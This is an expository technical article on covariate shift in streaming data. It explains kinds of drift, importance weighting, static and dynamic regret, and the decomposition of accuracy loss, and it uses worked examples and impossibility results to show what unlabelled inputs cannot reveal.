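# Covariate shift in streaming data and the limits of adapting without labels

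## The setting: labelled training data, then an unlabelled stream

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a machine-learning model's inputs while the correct label for any given input stays the same. It is one of several ways the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data. Supervised learning fits a model to inputs paired with their correct labels, and the standard guarantees assume that later inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training inputs. This assumption often fails after deployment, and it fails repeatedly in streaming applications because the inputs arrive over weeks or years and their distribution keeps changing.

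Labels for the new inputs are often missing as well. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises wild animals from sensor signals. The mix of species varies with place and season, and it is hard to label the signals in time. *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes speaker identification, where the features of a voice vary with the recording session, the surroundings, and the speaker's physical condition and emotions. The unlabelled inputs carry some information about the change, but it is hard to decide how fast a model should adapt when nobody can check whether adapting helped.

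### The protocol

Most theoretical work on the problem uses a protocol with two stages. Before deployment, a developer collects labelled examples (x, y), where x is the input and y the label, from a source distribution p₀(x, y) and uses them to train an initial model with parameters θ₁. After deployment, a small batch of inputs arrives from the current distribution pₜ(x) in each round t = 1, 2, …, T, and the model predicts a label for each input. An algorithm may then use the batch to update the parameters from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. Each input has a true label, but the algorithm never receives it. A model that is never updated after deployment is called the frozen model, and it is the baseline that any adaptation has to beat.

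The setting varies between papers, which matters for later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues analyse the sparsest case, a single input per round. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model process a batch before updating, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines test-time adaptation as updating before predicting, so the model can use a batch to improve its predictions on that same batch. The methods of Bai and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues reuse the labelled source data throughout the stream, while test-time adaptation usually uses only the trained model. This suits applications such as medicine, where privacy may prevent sharing the training data.

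### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain and snow change the images but not what counts as a car.

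Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. The wildlife monitor would face label shift if foxes became more common in autumn but looked the same as before.

Under concept drift, p(y | x) changes. Gama et al. (2013) give the example of a reader who follows an online news stream. The distribution of incoming articles may stay the same, but the reader's interests change, so an article that once deserved the label "interesting" no longer does.

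These categories overlap. Suppose foxes and badgers are equally likely to produce a particular blurred image. If the two animals are equally common, the probability of "fox" given that image is 0.5. If foxes later make up nine tenths of the animals, it rises to 0.9, although p(x | y) has not changed. Label shift therefore usually changes p(y | x) too, in a way that the class frequencies fully determine, and it is compatible with covariate shift only where the input leaves no doubt about the label. A developer therefore has to choose which of the two to assume. As a rule of thumb, Liang and colleagues suggest covariate shift for problems in which the input causes the label, and label shift for those in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

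Research on data streams mostly uses "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) follows this usage and distinguishes "virtual" drift, a change in p(x), from "real" drift, a change in p(y | x). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), however, uses the term only for cases in which p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. Below, concept drift means a change in p(y | x), whether or not p(x) also changes.

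### How a shift unfolds over time

The same shift can happen at different speeds. Cerqueira and colleagues define a drift's width as the distance in the stream between the point where it starts and the point where it is complete, so an abrupt drift has a width of zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the change in consumer behaviour at the onset of COVID-19 and sudden equipment failure as examples of abrupt drift.

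A gradual drift has a positive width. In the strict sense, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and a growing share of the inputs comes from the new one. If a single distribution moves continuously through intermediate states, as when a camera lens slowly clouds over, many authors call the drift incremental. The boundary between the two is contested. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives card fraud as an example of incremental drift. As customers receive cards with a new type of chip, new types of fraud become more common, until everyone has a new card and the drift stops. Old and new fraud coexist in the meantime, so the same example would be gradual under the definition in Cerqueira and colleagues. For an algorithm without labels, the distinction matters less than the speed of the drift, and "gradual" can cover both.

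In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, for example when snow comes back each winter. What an algorithm stored about the last winter then becomes useful again, which is a reason not to discard data just because it is old.

Temporal correlation, the dependence between inputs that arrive close together, is easy to mistake for drift. A hundred consecutive video frames from a car waiting at a red light contain little more information than one frame. They also look very different from the training data as a whole, even if the car's driving conditions over a month match that data exactly. Zhou and colleagues therefore model changes in the distribution separately from the dependence between neighbouring batches.

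### Risk, density ratio and support

A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model with parameters θ in round t is its expected loss on the current distribution:

Rₜ(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from pₜ.

With the 0–1 penalty, risk is the error rate. Some error may be unavoidable, so theorems usually bound the excess risk, which is the model's risk minus that of a stated competitor. Zhang and colleagues compare the model in each round with the best model in the same class for that round. Zhou and colleagues use a weaker competitor, chosen from a neighbourhood of the initial parameters to minimise a proxy loss that an algorithm can compute without labels. They then evaluate this competitor with the true loss. Its definition alone does not rule out a higher risk than the frozen model's, so a small excess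 risk relative to it does not show that adaptation was worthwhile.

The density ratio measures how the inputs have moved:

rₜ(x) = pₜ(x) / p₀(x).

Suppose that 2% of the source images and 40% of the current ones show snow, and that the distributions within the snowy group and within the remaining images have not changed. The ratio is then 0.40 / 0.02, or 20, for every snowy image and 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61, for every other image. Importance weighting, which retrains the model on the source examples with these ratios as weights, would count each snowy example twenty times.

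Reweighting only works if the inputs in the stream lie within the support of the source distribution, the region to which p₀ gives some probability. Outside the support, the density ratio has a zero denominator, and no reweighting of the source data can supply the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the ratio never exceeds a finite constant B. For label shift, Bai and colleagues similarly assume that every class has a positive frequency in the source data. The support condition fails even in a standard example of covariate shift, where a car detector trained only on sunny days is used in snow.

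### Static and dynamic regret

Risk describes one round. To judge an algorithm over a whole stream, theorists add up its risks and subtract the total of a comparator; the difference is the regret. Static regret uses the best single model for the entire stream, chosen with hindsight:

Static regret = Σₜ Rₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ Rₜ(θ).

Dynamic regret allows the comparator to change in every round:

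Dynamic regret = Σₜ Rₜ(θₜ) − Σₜ min over θ of Rₜ(θ).

A hypothetical three-round stream shows the difference. The only available models are A, which suits sunny images, and B, which suits snowy ones. The algorithm starts with A and in each later round uses the model that suited the previous round. The entries are risks.

| | Round 1 (sun) | Round 2 (snow) | Round 3 (sun) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
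| Model A throughout | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Model B throughout | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Best model in each round | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Algorithm one round behind | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The best fixed model is A, so the algorithm has a static regret of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Its dynamic regret is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Leaving A frozen would have given a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 0.25, so trying to follow the weather made things worse by both measures. If the snow had stayed for the third round, the algorithm would have done better than the frozen model, with a total of 0.65 against 0.90. The best sequence would have totalled 0.40, giving a dynamic regret of 0.25 for the algorithm and 0.50 for the frozen model.

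Bai and colleagues prefer dynamic regret for changing environments because no single model can be expected to do well throughout, so a low static regret may only mean that the comparator was poor. The average excess risk in Zhang and colleagues is dynamic regret divided by the number of rounds, which is 0.15 for the algorithm in the table. Zhou and colleagues object that regret emphasises cumulative performance, whereas users of a deployed model also care how quickly it recovers after a shift and how reliable it is at each moment. All these measures are meant for analysing algorithms, and an operator without labels cannot fill in any of the cells in such a table.

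### What "target-free" means

The word "target" has two meanings in this field. In domain adaptation, the target domain is the distribution on which the model has to work. In statistics, the target is the value to predict. "Target-free" uses the statistical meaning. The algorithm receives inputs from the deployment stream but no labels. "Label-free" avoids the ambiguity. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a wider category, test-time learning, in which a deployed model may also use feedback from users, tools or its environment. Label-free adaptation is the part of that category that uses no such feedback.

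Unsupervised domain adaptation also lacks labels for the target domain, but it starts with a large unlabelled sample from that domain, normally together with the source data. Source-free domain adaptation drops the source data and keeps the large sample. According to Liang and colleagues, the algorithm can go through all the test batches several times before making any final predictions, while the online version processes each batch only once. The target domain in the classical problem is also fixed, so more data improves the estimate of it, which is why Zhang and colleagues call that problem "one-step" adaptation. On a moving stream, the distribution may change again before a large sample has accumulated.

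Online learning also works on a stream, but in its usual form the correct label arrives after each prediction, so the algorithm can compute its loss and correct itself. *Online Label Shift* (2023) studies two versions of its problem, one with a few unlabelled inputs per round and one with labelled samples. Stream-mining researchers call the wait for a label "verification latency". *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null latency (the label comes at once), intermediate latency (it comes after a finite delay) and extreme latency (it never comes). The protocol above is the extreme case, with labels only at the start. A fraud model whose labels take three months to arrive has much the same problem with the most recent three months of data.

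### Adaptivity against stability

Every algorithm for this setting has to decide how much of the past to use. An algorithm that reacts fast relies on the few most recent inputs, so its estimates are noisy. If half of all current images show snow, an estimate of that share from 10 independent images has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 images the error falls to 1.6 points, but if images arrive ten at a time, the oldest are a hundred rounds old and may show weather that has passed. Zhang and colleagues describe the choice in terms of variance, which is high when an estimate uses only the current round, and bias, which can be high when it uses the whole history and the distribution has moved far. The right window depends on the speed of the drift, which the operator does not know. The operator also cannot run a fast and a slow version side by side and keep the one that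 makes fewer errors, because counting errors requires labels. A fast version that reacts to noise can therefore look just like one that tracks a real change.

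## How changing inputs raise the error of a fixed model

A fixed model's risk can rise even when the correct label for every input stays the same, because a model rarely errs equally on all inputs. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss on input x. The model's risk in round t is the average of L(x) over inputs drawn from pₜ. Covariate shift doesn't change L(x), so the risk rises only if the stream moves towards inputs with higher L(x).

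Some of the rise in error may be unavoidable, because the new inputs can be harder for any model. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates this part from the avoidable loss in a simulation, by comparing a predictor trained on source data with an oracle predictor derived directly from the current distribution. The oracle's accuracy also changes with the shift, so only the gap between the two predictors, which corresponds to the excess risk, measures the avoidable loss.

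Changing inputs can raise a fixed model's error in three ways. The model may be misspecified, so that its best fit depends on where the inputs lie. The source data may contain few or no examples from the region the stream moves to. Or a neural network may rely on averages that were stored during training and no longer match its inputs.

### A line fitted to a curve

A misspecified model cannot be right everywhere, and training makes it most accurate where source inputs are common. Suppose the label is exactly y = x², the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and a developer fits a straight line by least squares. The best line is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180. The inputs then shift to a uniform distribution on another interval.

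| Current inputs | Error of the frozen line x − 1/6 | Best line for these inputs | Error of the best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1/180 | x − 1/6 | 1/180 |
| [0.5, 1] | 1/180 | 1.5x − 13/24 | 1/2880 |
| [1, 2] | 241/180 | 3x − 13/6 | 1/180 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. On an interval with midpoint m and width h, x² equals (x − m)² + 2mx − m². A line can match the last two terms exactly, but its best approximation to (x − m)² is that term's average, h²/12. This leaves an error of h⁴/180, so halving the width divides the best line's error by sixteen.

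When the inputs move to [0.5, 1], the error of the frozen line does not change. An operator who tracked the error, even with every label, would not notice that another line would now fit much better. The source data are enough to find that line, because about half of the labelled examples lie between 0.5 and 1, and a line fitted to those alone will be close to the best one. Importance weighting applies the same idea to less clear-cut changes.

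Moving the inputs to [1, 2] multiplies the error by 241. A straight line could fit the curve well there too, but the source data contain no examples from that interval. They fit x² and a curve that follows x² up to 1 and is flat afterwards equally well. A developer can therefore correct this error only with new labels or an assumption about the curve's shape.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) traces the study of covariate shift to Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000), who examined how ordinary maximum likelihood behaves when the inputs shift and proposed weighting the source examples. Weighting helps considerably if the model is misspecified. More source data does not remove the need for weighting. Even with unlimited examples from [0, 1], least squares still returns x − 1/6.

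### Thin or missing source data

In practice, the source data often contain a few examples from the new region, which may or may not be enough. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) compared the two situations using US census data in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a person has a job, then applied the forests to the general population.

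In one experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. Most of them were still in school, so their employment status was easy to predict. The model's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points, to 66%, on the general population. A new model trained on additional samples from all ages reached 73%.

In the other experiment, the source data overrepresented young people but included some older people. The model lost about 7 points and reached 69%. Retraining on the same data, reweighted to match the general population, raised this to 80%. The gain was larger than the loss, which is possible because, as in the line example, a refit can improve on a frozen model even where the shift has not raised the frozen model's error. However, reweighting old data did better here than collecting new data did in the first experiment, which is odd and a reason for some caution about the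 size of the gain.

### Stored statistics that no longer match

Many neural networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers rescale each internal signal by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. They also keep running averages of both numbers, which they normally use after deployment. Later layers therefore receive signals centred on zero, as long as the inputs resemble the training data.

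Suppose a signal had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers these to 2 and 1. Normalising with the stored training values gives the foggy signal a mean of (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Many networks then set negative values to zero. If the signal is roughly normally distributed, half of its values stay above zero in clear weather but only about 0.1% do in fog. The later layers lose nearly all of the signal, although the foggy images may still contain the feature it measures.

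The stored mean and standard deviation are formally parameters like any others, and a network with outdated values fits the new inputs badly. They deserve separate treatment because an operator can re-estimate them without labels. In the example, replacing 5 and 2 with 2 and 1 restores the signal. The same step can do harm when the new mean reflects a real change in what the inputs show. If the signal detects snow and most current images show snow, its average should be high, and recentring it removes information that the classifier needs.

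### Why a well-specified model needs no correction

Fitting a quadratic instead of a line avoids the problem. Any three noise-free points in [0, 1] determine y = x² exactly, so the predictions are also right on [1, 2].

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. Maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make the observed labels most probable; with normally distributed noise it is the same as least squares. Ge and colleagues apply it to n source examples and do not use the current inputs. If the model is well-specified, and if some regularity conditions hold, the excess risk on the current distribution is with high probability at most of the order of

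Tr(Jₜ J₀⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. J₀ and Jₜ are the Fisher information matrices for the source and current inputs. They measure how precisely labels at those inputs determine the parameters. The inverse of J₀ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training, while Jₜ describes how much an error in each parameter costs on the current inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up these costs.

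For any fixed shift with a finite trace, the bound falls to zero as n grows, even if the density ratio is unbounded. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. This lower bound applies to each fixed pair of input distributions, so even knowing the current input distribution exactly would not help beyond that factor. Adapting without labels can therefore do little to improve a model that satisfies these conditions.

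The same formula shows how a shift affects a model trained on finite data. For linear regression with d features, Ge and colleagues take source inputs from a standard normal distribution, then move the mean by a vector α and multiply the standard deviation by σ to get the target inputs. The trace becomes ‖α‖² + σ²d. With 100 features and no shift, it is 100. Moving the mean of every feature by one standard deviation doubles it, so the developer would need about twice as many source examples for the same guarantee.

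The number of source examples needed can rise much faster when a model must extrapolate. If the labels in the x² example contain noise, the trace for a quadratic is 3 while the inputs stay on [0, 1] and 255 after they move to [1, 2], so reaching the same excess error takes about 85 times as many source examples. A cubic is just as well-specified, since it also contains y = x², but its trace rises from 4 to 5,884. After the shift, the cubic therefore needs about 23 times as many source examples as the quadratic because of one unnecessary term.

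Covariate shift remains a problem when data are finite. A flexible model is more likely to be able to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs, but its predictions are unreliable where source examples are scarce. A restricted model is more stable but usually misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship exactly. Zhang and colleagues accept that a large, well-specified model with unlimited source data would need no adaptation, but they assume misspecification because developers with finite data restrict their models so that they generalise.

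Ge and colleagues, by contrast, argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well-specified in practice. Their theorem gives this argument limited support because it applies only above a minimum sample size, which for logistic regression is of the order of d⁴(1 + r⁶), where d is the number of features and r is the size of the shift. With 100 features and no shift, this is already 100 million examples. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not be tight, but as it stands the theorem provides little evidence about networks with more parameters than training examples. The gain from reweighting in the census experiment also suggests that even a flexible method such as a random forest can benefit from a correction.

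### Measured decay over time

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) measured how prediction error grows as a model ages. The study used 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the prices of 11 shares. It applied four methods to each dataset: ridge regression, a random forest, gradient boosting (an ensemble of decision trees built one after another) and a neural network.

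Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments on archived data. In each, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year, and tested it a random number of days later. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training. They kept only combinations in which the model initially explained 70–90% of the variance, and excluded datasets in which the quantity to predict changed abruptly.

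The error grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. In some it rose slowly, while in others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Sometimes the median error hardly changed but the spread between good and bad outcomes widened. On one dataset the neural network predicted accurately for a year and then began to deteriorate, while ridge regression remained accurate throughout.

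When the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same, so does a fixed model's expected error. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift alone cannot explain this ageing, which they treat as a separate phenomenon, but that goes too far if it means that a fixed model can age without any change in the data. Their comparison does show that the same drift can harm one model and not another, which is a narrower but still useful finding. Some of these differences are predictable from how the models work. A random forest, for instance, predicts averages of its training labels, so it cannot predict a share price above the training year's maximum.

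The 91% figure is also less general than it looks, because airports and shares account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and datasets of the same kind probably drift in similar ways. The figure measures how often the error grew, not by how much. Vela and colleagues also compare later error with earlier error, rather than with the error of the best model for the later data, so their ratio also rises when the task becomes harder.

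*Wild-Time* (2022) is a benchmark of changes over time, with six classification and regression tasks drawn from five datasets in areas that include facial recognition, news and healthcare. On all six tasks, models performed much worse on data from outside the training period than on data from within it. The benchmark also compared 13 training approaches, including continual learning and methods for learning features that remain valid as conditions change. None was consistently more robust over time than ordinary training.

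Evidence from live systems is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Wong et al., which found that a sepsis risk model used at hundreds of US hospitals performed substantially worse than its vendor claimed. The difference may be due to the passage of time, differences between hospitals or an optimistic initial evaluation.

### How much of the loss is covariate shift?

None of these measurements shows whether the inputs changed or the correct labels did. Cai and colleagues developed a method to separate the two when labelled examples from both periods are available. It compares the model's losses on inputs that are common in both distributions, because p(y | x) can be compared only where both provide data. For this purpose they define a shared distribution

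s(x) ∝ p₀(x) pₜ(x) / (p₀(x) + pₜ(x)),

which is high only where both densities are high. Let L₀(x) be the frozen model's expected loss at x under the source relation between inputs and labels, and Lₜ(x) its expected loss under the current relation. The change in risk is then the sum of three terms:

(Eₛ[L₀] − E₀[L₀]) + Eₛ[Lₜ − L₀] + (Eₜ[Lₜ] − Eₛ[Lₜ]).

The subscript of each E is the input distribution used for the average. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes the labels, so it measures a change in p(y | x). The first and last terms measure changes in the inputs. The first is large if the stream contains more of the inputs that the model already had high error on in training, and the last is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from current ones,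 then use its probabilities to weight both samples so that they resemble s(x).

They tested the method on an employment model trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61% instead of 70%. They had deliberately left each person's level of education out of the model's inputs. The method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to a change in p(y | x), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two input terms. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

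The experiment shows that a missing variable can turn covariate shift into concept drift. Suppose that, within one demographic group, 80% of graduates and 50% of other people have jobs in both states. If graduates make up 20% of the group in one state and 60% in the other, the group's employment rate is 56% in the first and 68% in the second. For a model that includes education as an input, only the input distribution differs between the states, but if education is left out, p(y | x) differs.

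In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to tabular data, mostly from the US census. The table lists eight of their comparisons. The last column gives R², which measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy on source data, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

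| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to change in p(y \| x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
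| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues examine 169 pairs of source and target data with a loss of more than 8 points, and attribute most of the losses mainly to a change in p(y | x). They put the share of such pairs at 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another. They suspect that missing variables are the usual cause. The move from California to Puerto Rico supports this, since adding a language variable reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. Namkoong explains in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that the model had failed mainly on occupations that require language skills, and that the two places have different official languages.

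The 2010 to 2017 row is the most relevant to a stream because it is the table's only comparison over time. Changing inputs account for about 5.6 points of its 6.4-point loss. This is a single case, and its loss is too small to count among the 169 pairs. But the high share for concept drift comes largely from comparisons between places, so we can't assume it also holds for one place over time.

The R² column matters for choosing a model before deployment. In both rows where input change dominates, the models that did better on source data also tended to do better after the shift. Where p(y | x) changed most, accuracy on source data predicted later accuracy much less well.

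Images may behave differently from tables. Liu and colleagues argue that a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, which leaves less room for missing variables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction, but as a premise for its own experiments, which also use census data, so it adds little independent confirmation.

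Cai and colleagues provide one direct measurement for images, using a model that classifies land use from satellite pictures. The model was trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of regions. They applied the decomposition to the features the network had learned, not to the raw pixels. Changes in the distribution of these features accounted for nearly all of the 7.4-point loss.

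Cai and colleagues examined the domain-adversarial neural network, which tries to make features look alike in both periods by learning ones that a classifier cannot easily assign to source or current data. The loss from changed features fell to 1.7 points, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3. The total was 7.0 points, almost as much as before, and the method did no better on the later images than ordinary training.

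When the inputs in the line example move from [0, 1] to [0.5, 1], all three terms of the decomposition are zero because the frozen line's error has not changed. The decomposition does not show that another line would have one sixteenth of that error. Liu and colleagues also use relative regret, which does measure this gap. It divides the frozen model's loss by that of the best model for the current data and subtracts 1, which gives 15 here. When the inputs move from [0, 1] to [1, 2], the decomposition is undefined because the two distributions do not overlap.

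Partial overlap between the source and current inputs can also distort the result. If labels change only for inputs that were rare or absent in the source data, the method includes the effect in the last of the three terms and so counts concept drift as covariate shift. More than half of the loss on the satellite images falls into this term. The split also requires labels from the current distribution, so an operator with only unlabelled inputs cannot calculate it.

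## What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Unlabelled inputs show where a stream has moved but not which labels are correct there. If the source data do not determine those labels either, no algorithm can recover them, even with more unlabelled inputs.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose every label is 0 or 1, the source inputs are uniform on {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the stream's inputs are uniform on {3, 4, 5, 6}. Two worlds are possible, and they differ only in the labels of 5 and 6.

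| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the source data | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability in the stream | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Label in World A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label in World B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both worlds satisfy covariate shift because each number's label stays the same within each world. They also produce the same labelled source examples and the same unlabelled inputs, with the same probabilities. A label-free algorithm therefore behaves identically in both, and any label it gives to 5 or 6 is wrong in exactly one of them. Each of these numbers makes up a quarter of the stream, so the algorithm's error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 1/2 and average at least 1/4. Random guessing does not help, because the probabilities of mislabelling 5 in World A and in World B still add up to 1.

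This argument holds for any number of inputs. After a million rounds, an algorithm may have estimated the input distribution almost perfectly and still have no information about the label of 5. Changing the prediction for 5 lowers the error rate by 25 points in one world and raises it by 25 points in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, no adaptation can beat a frozen model that is right about 3 and 4. The same reasoning limits estimating accuracy or choosing between adaptation methods without labels.

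A developer can resolve this ambiguity only by ruling out one of the worlds in advance. If the label is known to be 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, only World A is possible, and a threshold fitted to the source data classifies the whole stream correctly. This is the well-specified case, in which a fixed model needs no correction. But this knowledge has to come from outside the data, because the data fit both worlds equally well.

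### Why inputs cannot test for covariate shift

If p(y | x) can also change, more worlds are possible. In World C, the source data are the same as before, but the labels of 3 and 4 switch from 1 to 0 before the stream begins. The inputs are identical to those in World A. A model that made no errors on the source data is wrong about 3 and 4, which make up half of the stream.

Any statistical test based on source examples and unlabelled inputs raises an alarm with the same probability in World A and World C, so it cannot tell them apart. If its false-alarm rate under the covariate shift in World A is 5%, its chance of detecting the concept drift in World C is also 5%, however much data it uses. In practice, p(x) often changes when p(y | x) does, so an alarm about the inputs can be a useful warning, although it is evidence only about p(x).

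The developer therefore has to use knowledge of the task to justify assuming covariate shift. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of X-rays, where doctors are likely to reach the same diagnosis for a patient from images taken with similar but different equipment.

A wrong judgement can have serious consequences. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) construct two tasks with the same source data and unlabelled inputs, one with covariate shift and one without. In one version, the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and have label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The stream's inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1]. The available models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some value t and 0 from t upwards.

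Ordinary training chooses t = 0.7, which misclassifies only the tenth of source inputs above 0.9. Importance weighting counts only the source examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so it chooses t = 1.

| Correct label of the stream's inputs | Error of ordinary training | Error after importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the source data (covariate shift) | 100% | 0% |
| 0 (concept drift) | 0% | 100% |

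Reweighting completely repairs the model in the first case and completely ruins it in the second, but the operator sees the same data in both.

### An upper bound on the error after a shift

Guarantees for a shifted distribution usually depend on two quantities. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of models from which training can choose. The first quantity compares the input distributions, but only as far as models in H can register a difference:

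d = max over h, h′ in H of |P₀(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Pₜ(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|.

The divergence d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on current inputs. Two threshold models disagree exactly on an interval, so for them d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and current distributions assign to the same interval.

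The second quantity is the joint error, the smallest total error that a single model can achieve on both distributions:

λ = min over h in H of [R₀(h) + Rₜ(h)].

For problems with two labels, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every model h in H satisfies

Rₜ(h) ≤ R₀(h) + d + λ.

(They define the divergence as twice the d used here and halve it in the bound.) The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves the joint error. If h is wrong about a current input, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so the current error of h is at most Rₜ(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on current inputs. This rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most d, by the definition of d. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source inputs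 is at most R₀(h) + R₀(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

The bound does not assume covariate shift, since any change in the labels enters through λ. It also applies to a model that was never updated. Ben-David (2012) therefore remarks in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that such results indicate when domain adaptation is not needed.

An operator can estimate d from unlabelled inputs. The method is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from current ones, because a low error means a large divergence. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice the estimate is approximate. Sampling adds a further margin, which depends on the VC dimension v of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the margin in the bound is

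4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.19 for thresholds, which have a VC dimension of 1. For a class with a VC dimension of 100 it is about 1.8. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound is then empty.

The joint error is harder to estimate because computing it requires labels from the current distribution. Other learning bounds have the same limitation. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list two dozen groups of bounds and mark two thirds as containing a term that cannot be estimated. They note that quantifying this term usually takes at least some labelled data from the new distribution.

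### Why covariate shift and one other condition are not enough

If d and λ are both small, ordinary training on the source data succeeds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

They prove that a small divergence d alone does not guarantee that a learner can adapt without labels. For any ε > 0, there are source and stream distributions with d ≤ ε such that, for every label-free learner and any sample sizes, some labelling obeys covariate shift but gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 on the stream, with probability at least 1/2. A second theorem establishes the same result for a small joint error, with λ ≤ ε in place of d ≤ ε.

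The construction behind the first theorem interleaves the two distributions. The source inputs are uniform on the odd numbers from 1 to 2,000, all with label 0, and the stream's inputs are uniform on the even numbers in the same range. The counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so d is only 1/1,000 for thresholds.

The even numbers may all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no number occurs in both distributions. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so its error rates on the even numbers in the two cases add up to 1. If the even numbers have label 1, no threshold does well on both distributions, and λ is 1.

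A richer class that can label odd and even numbers separately would reduce λ to zero. But two of its models could disagree on every odd number and agree on every even one, so d would rise to 1. Enlarging the class therefore moves the problem from λ, which the operator cannot measure, to d, which the operator can.

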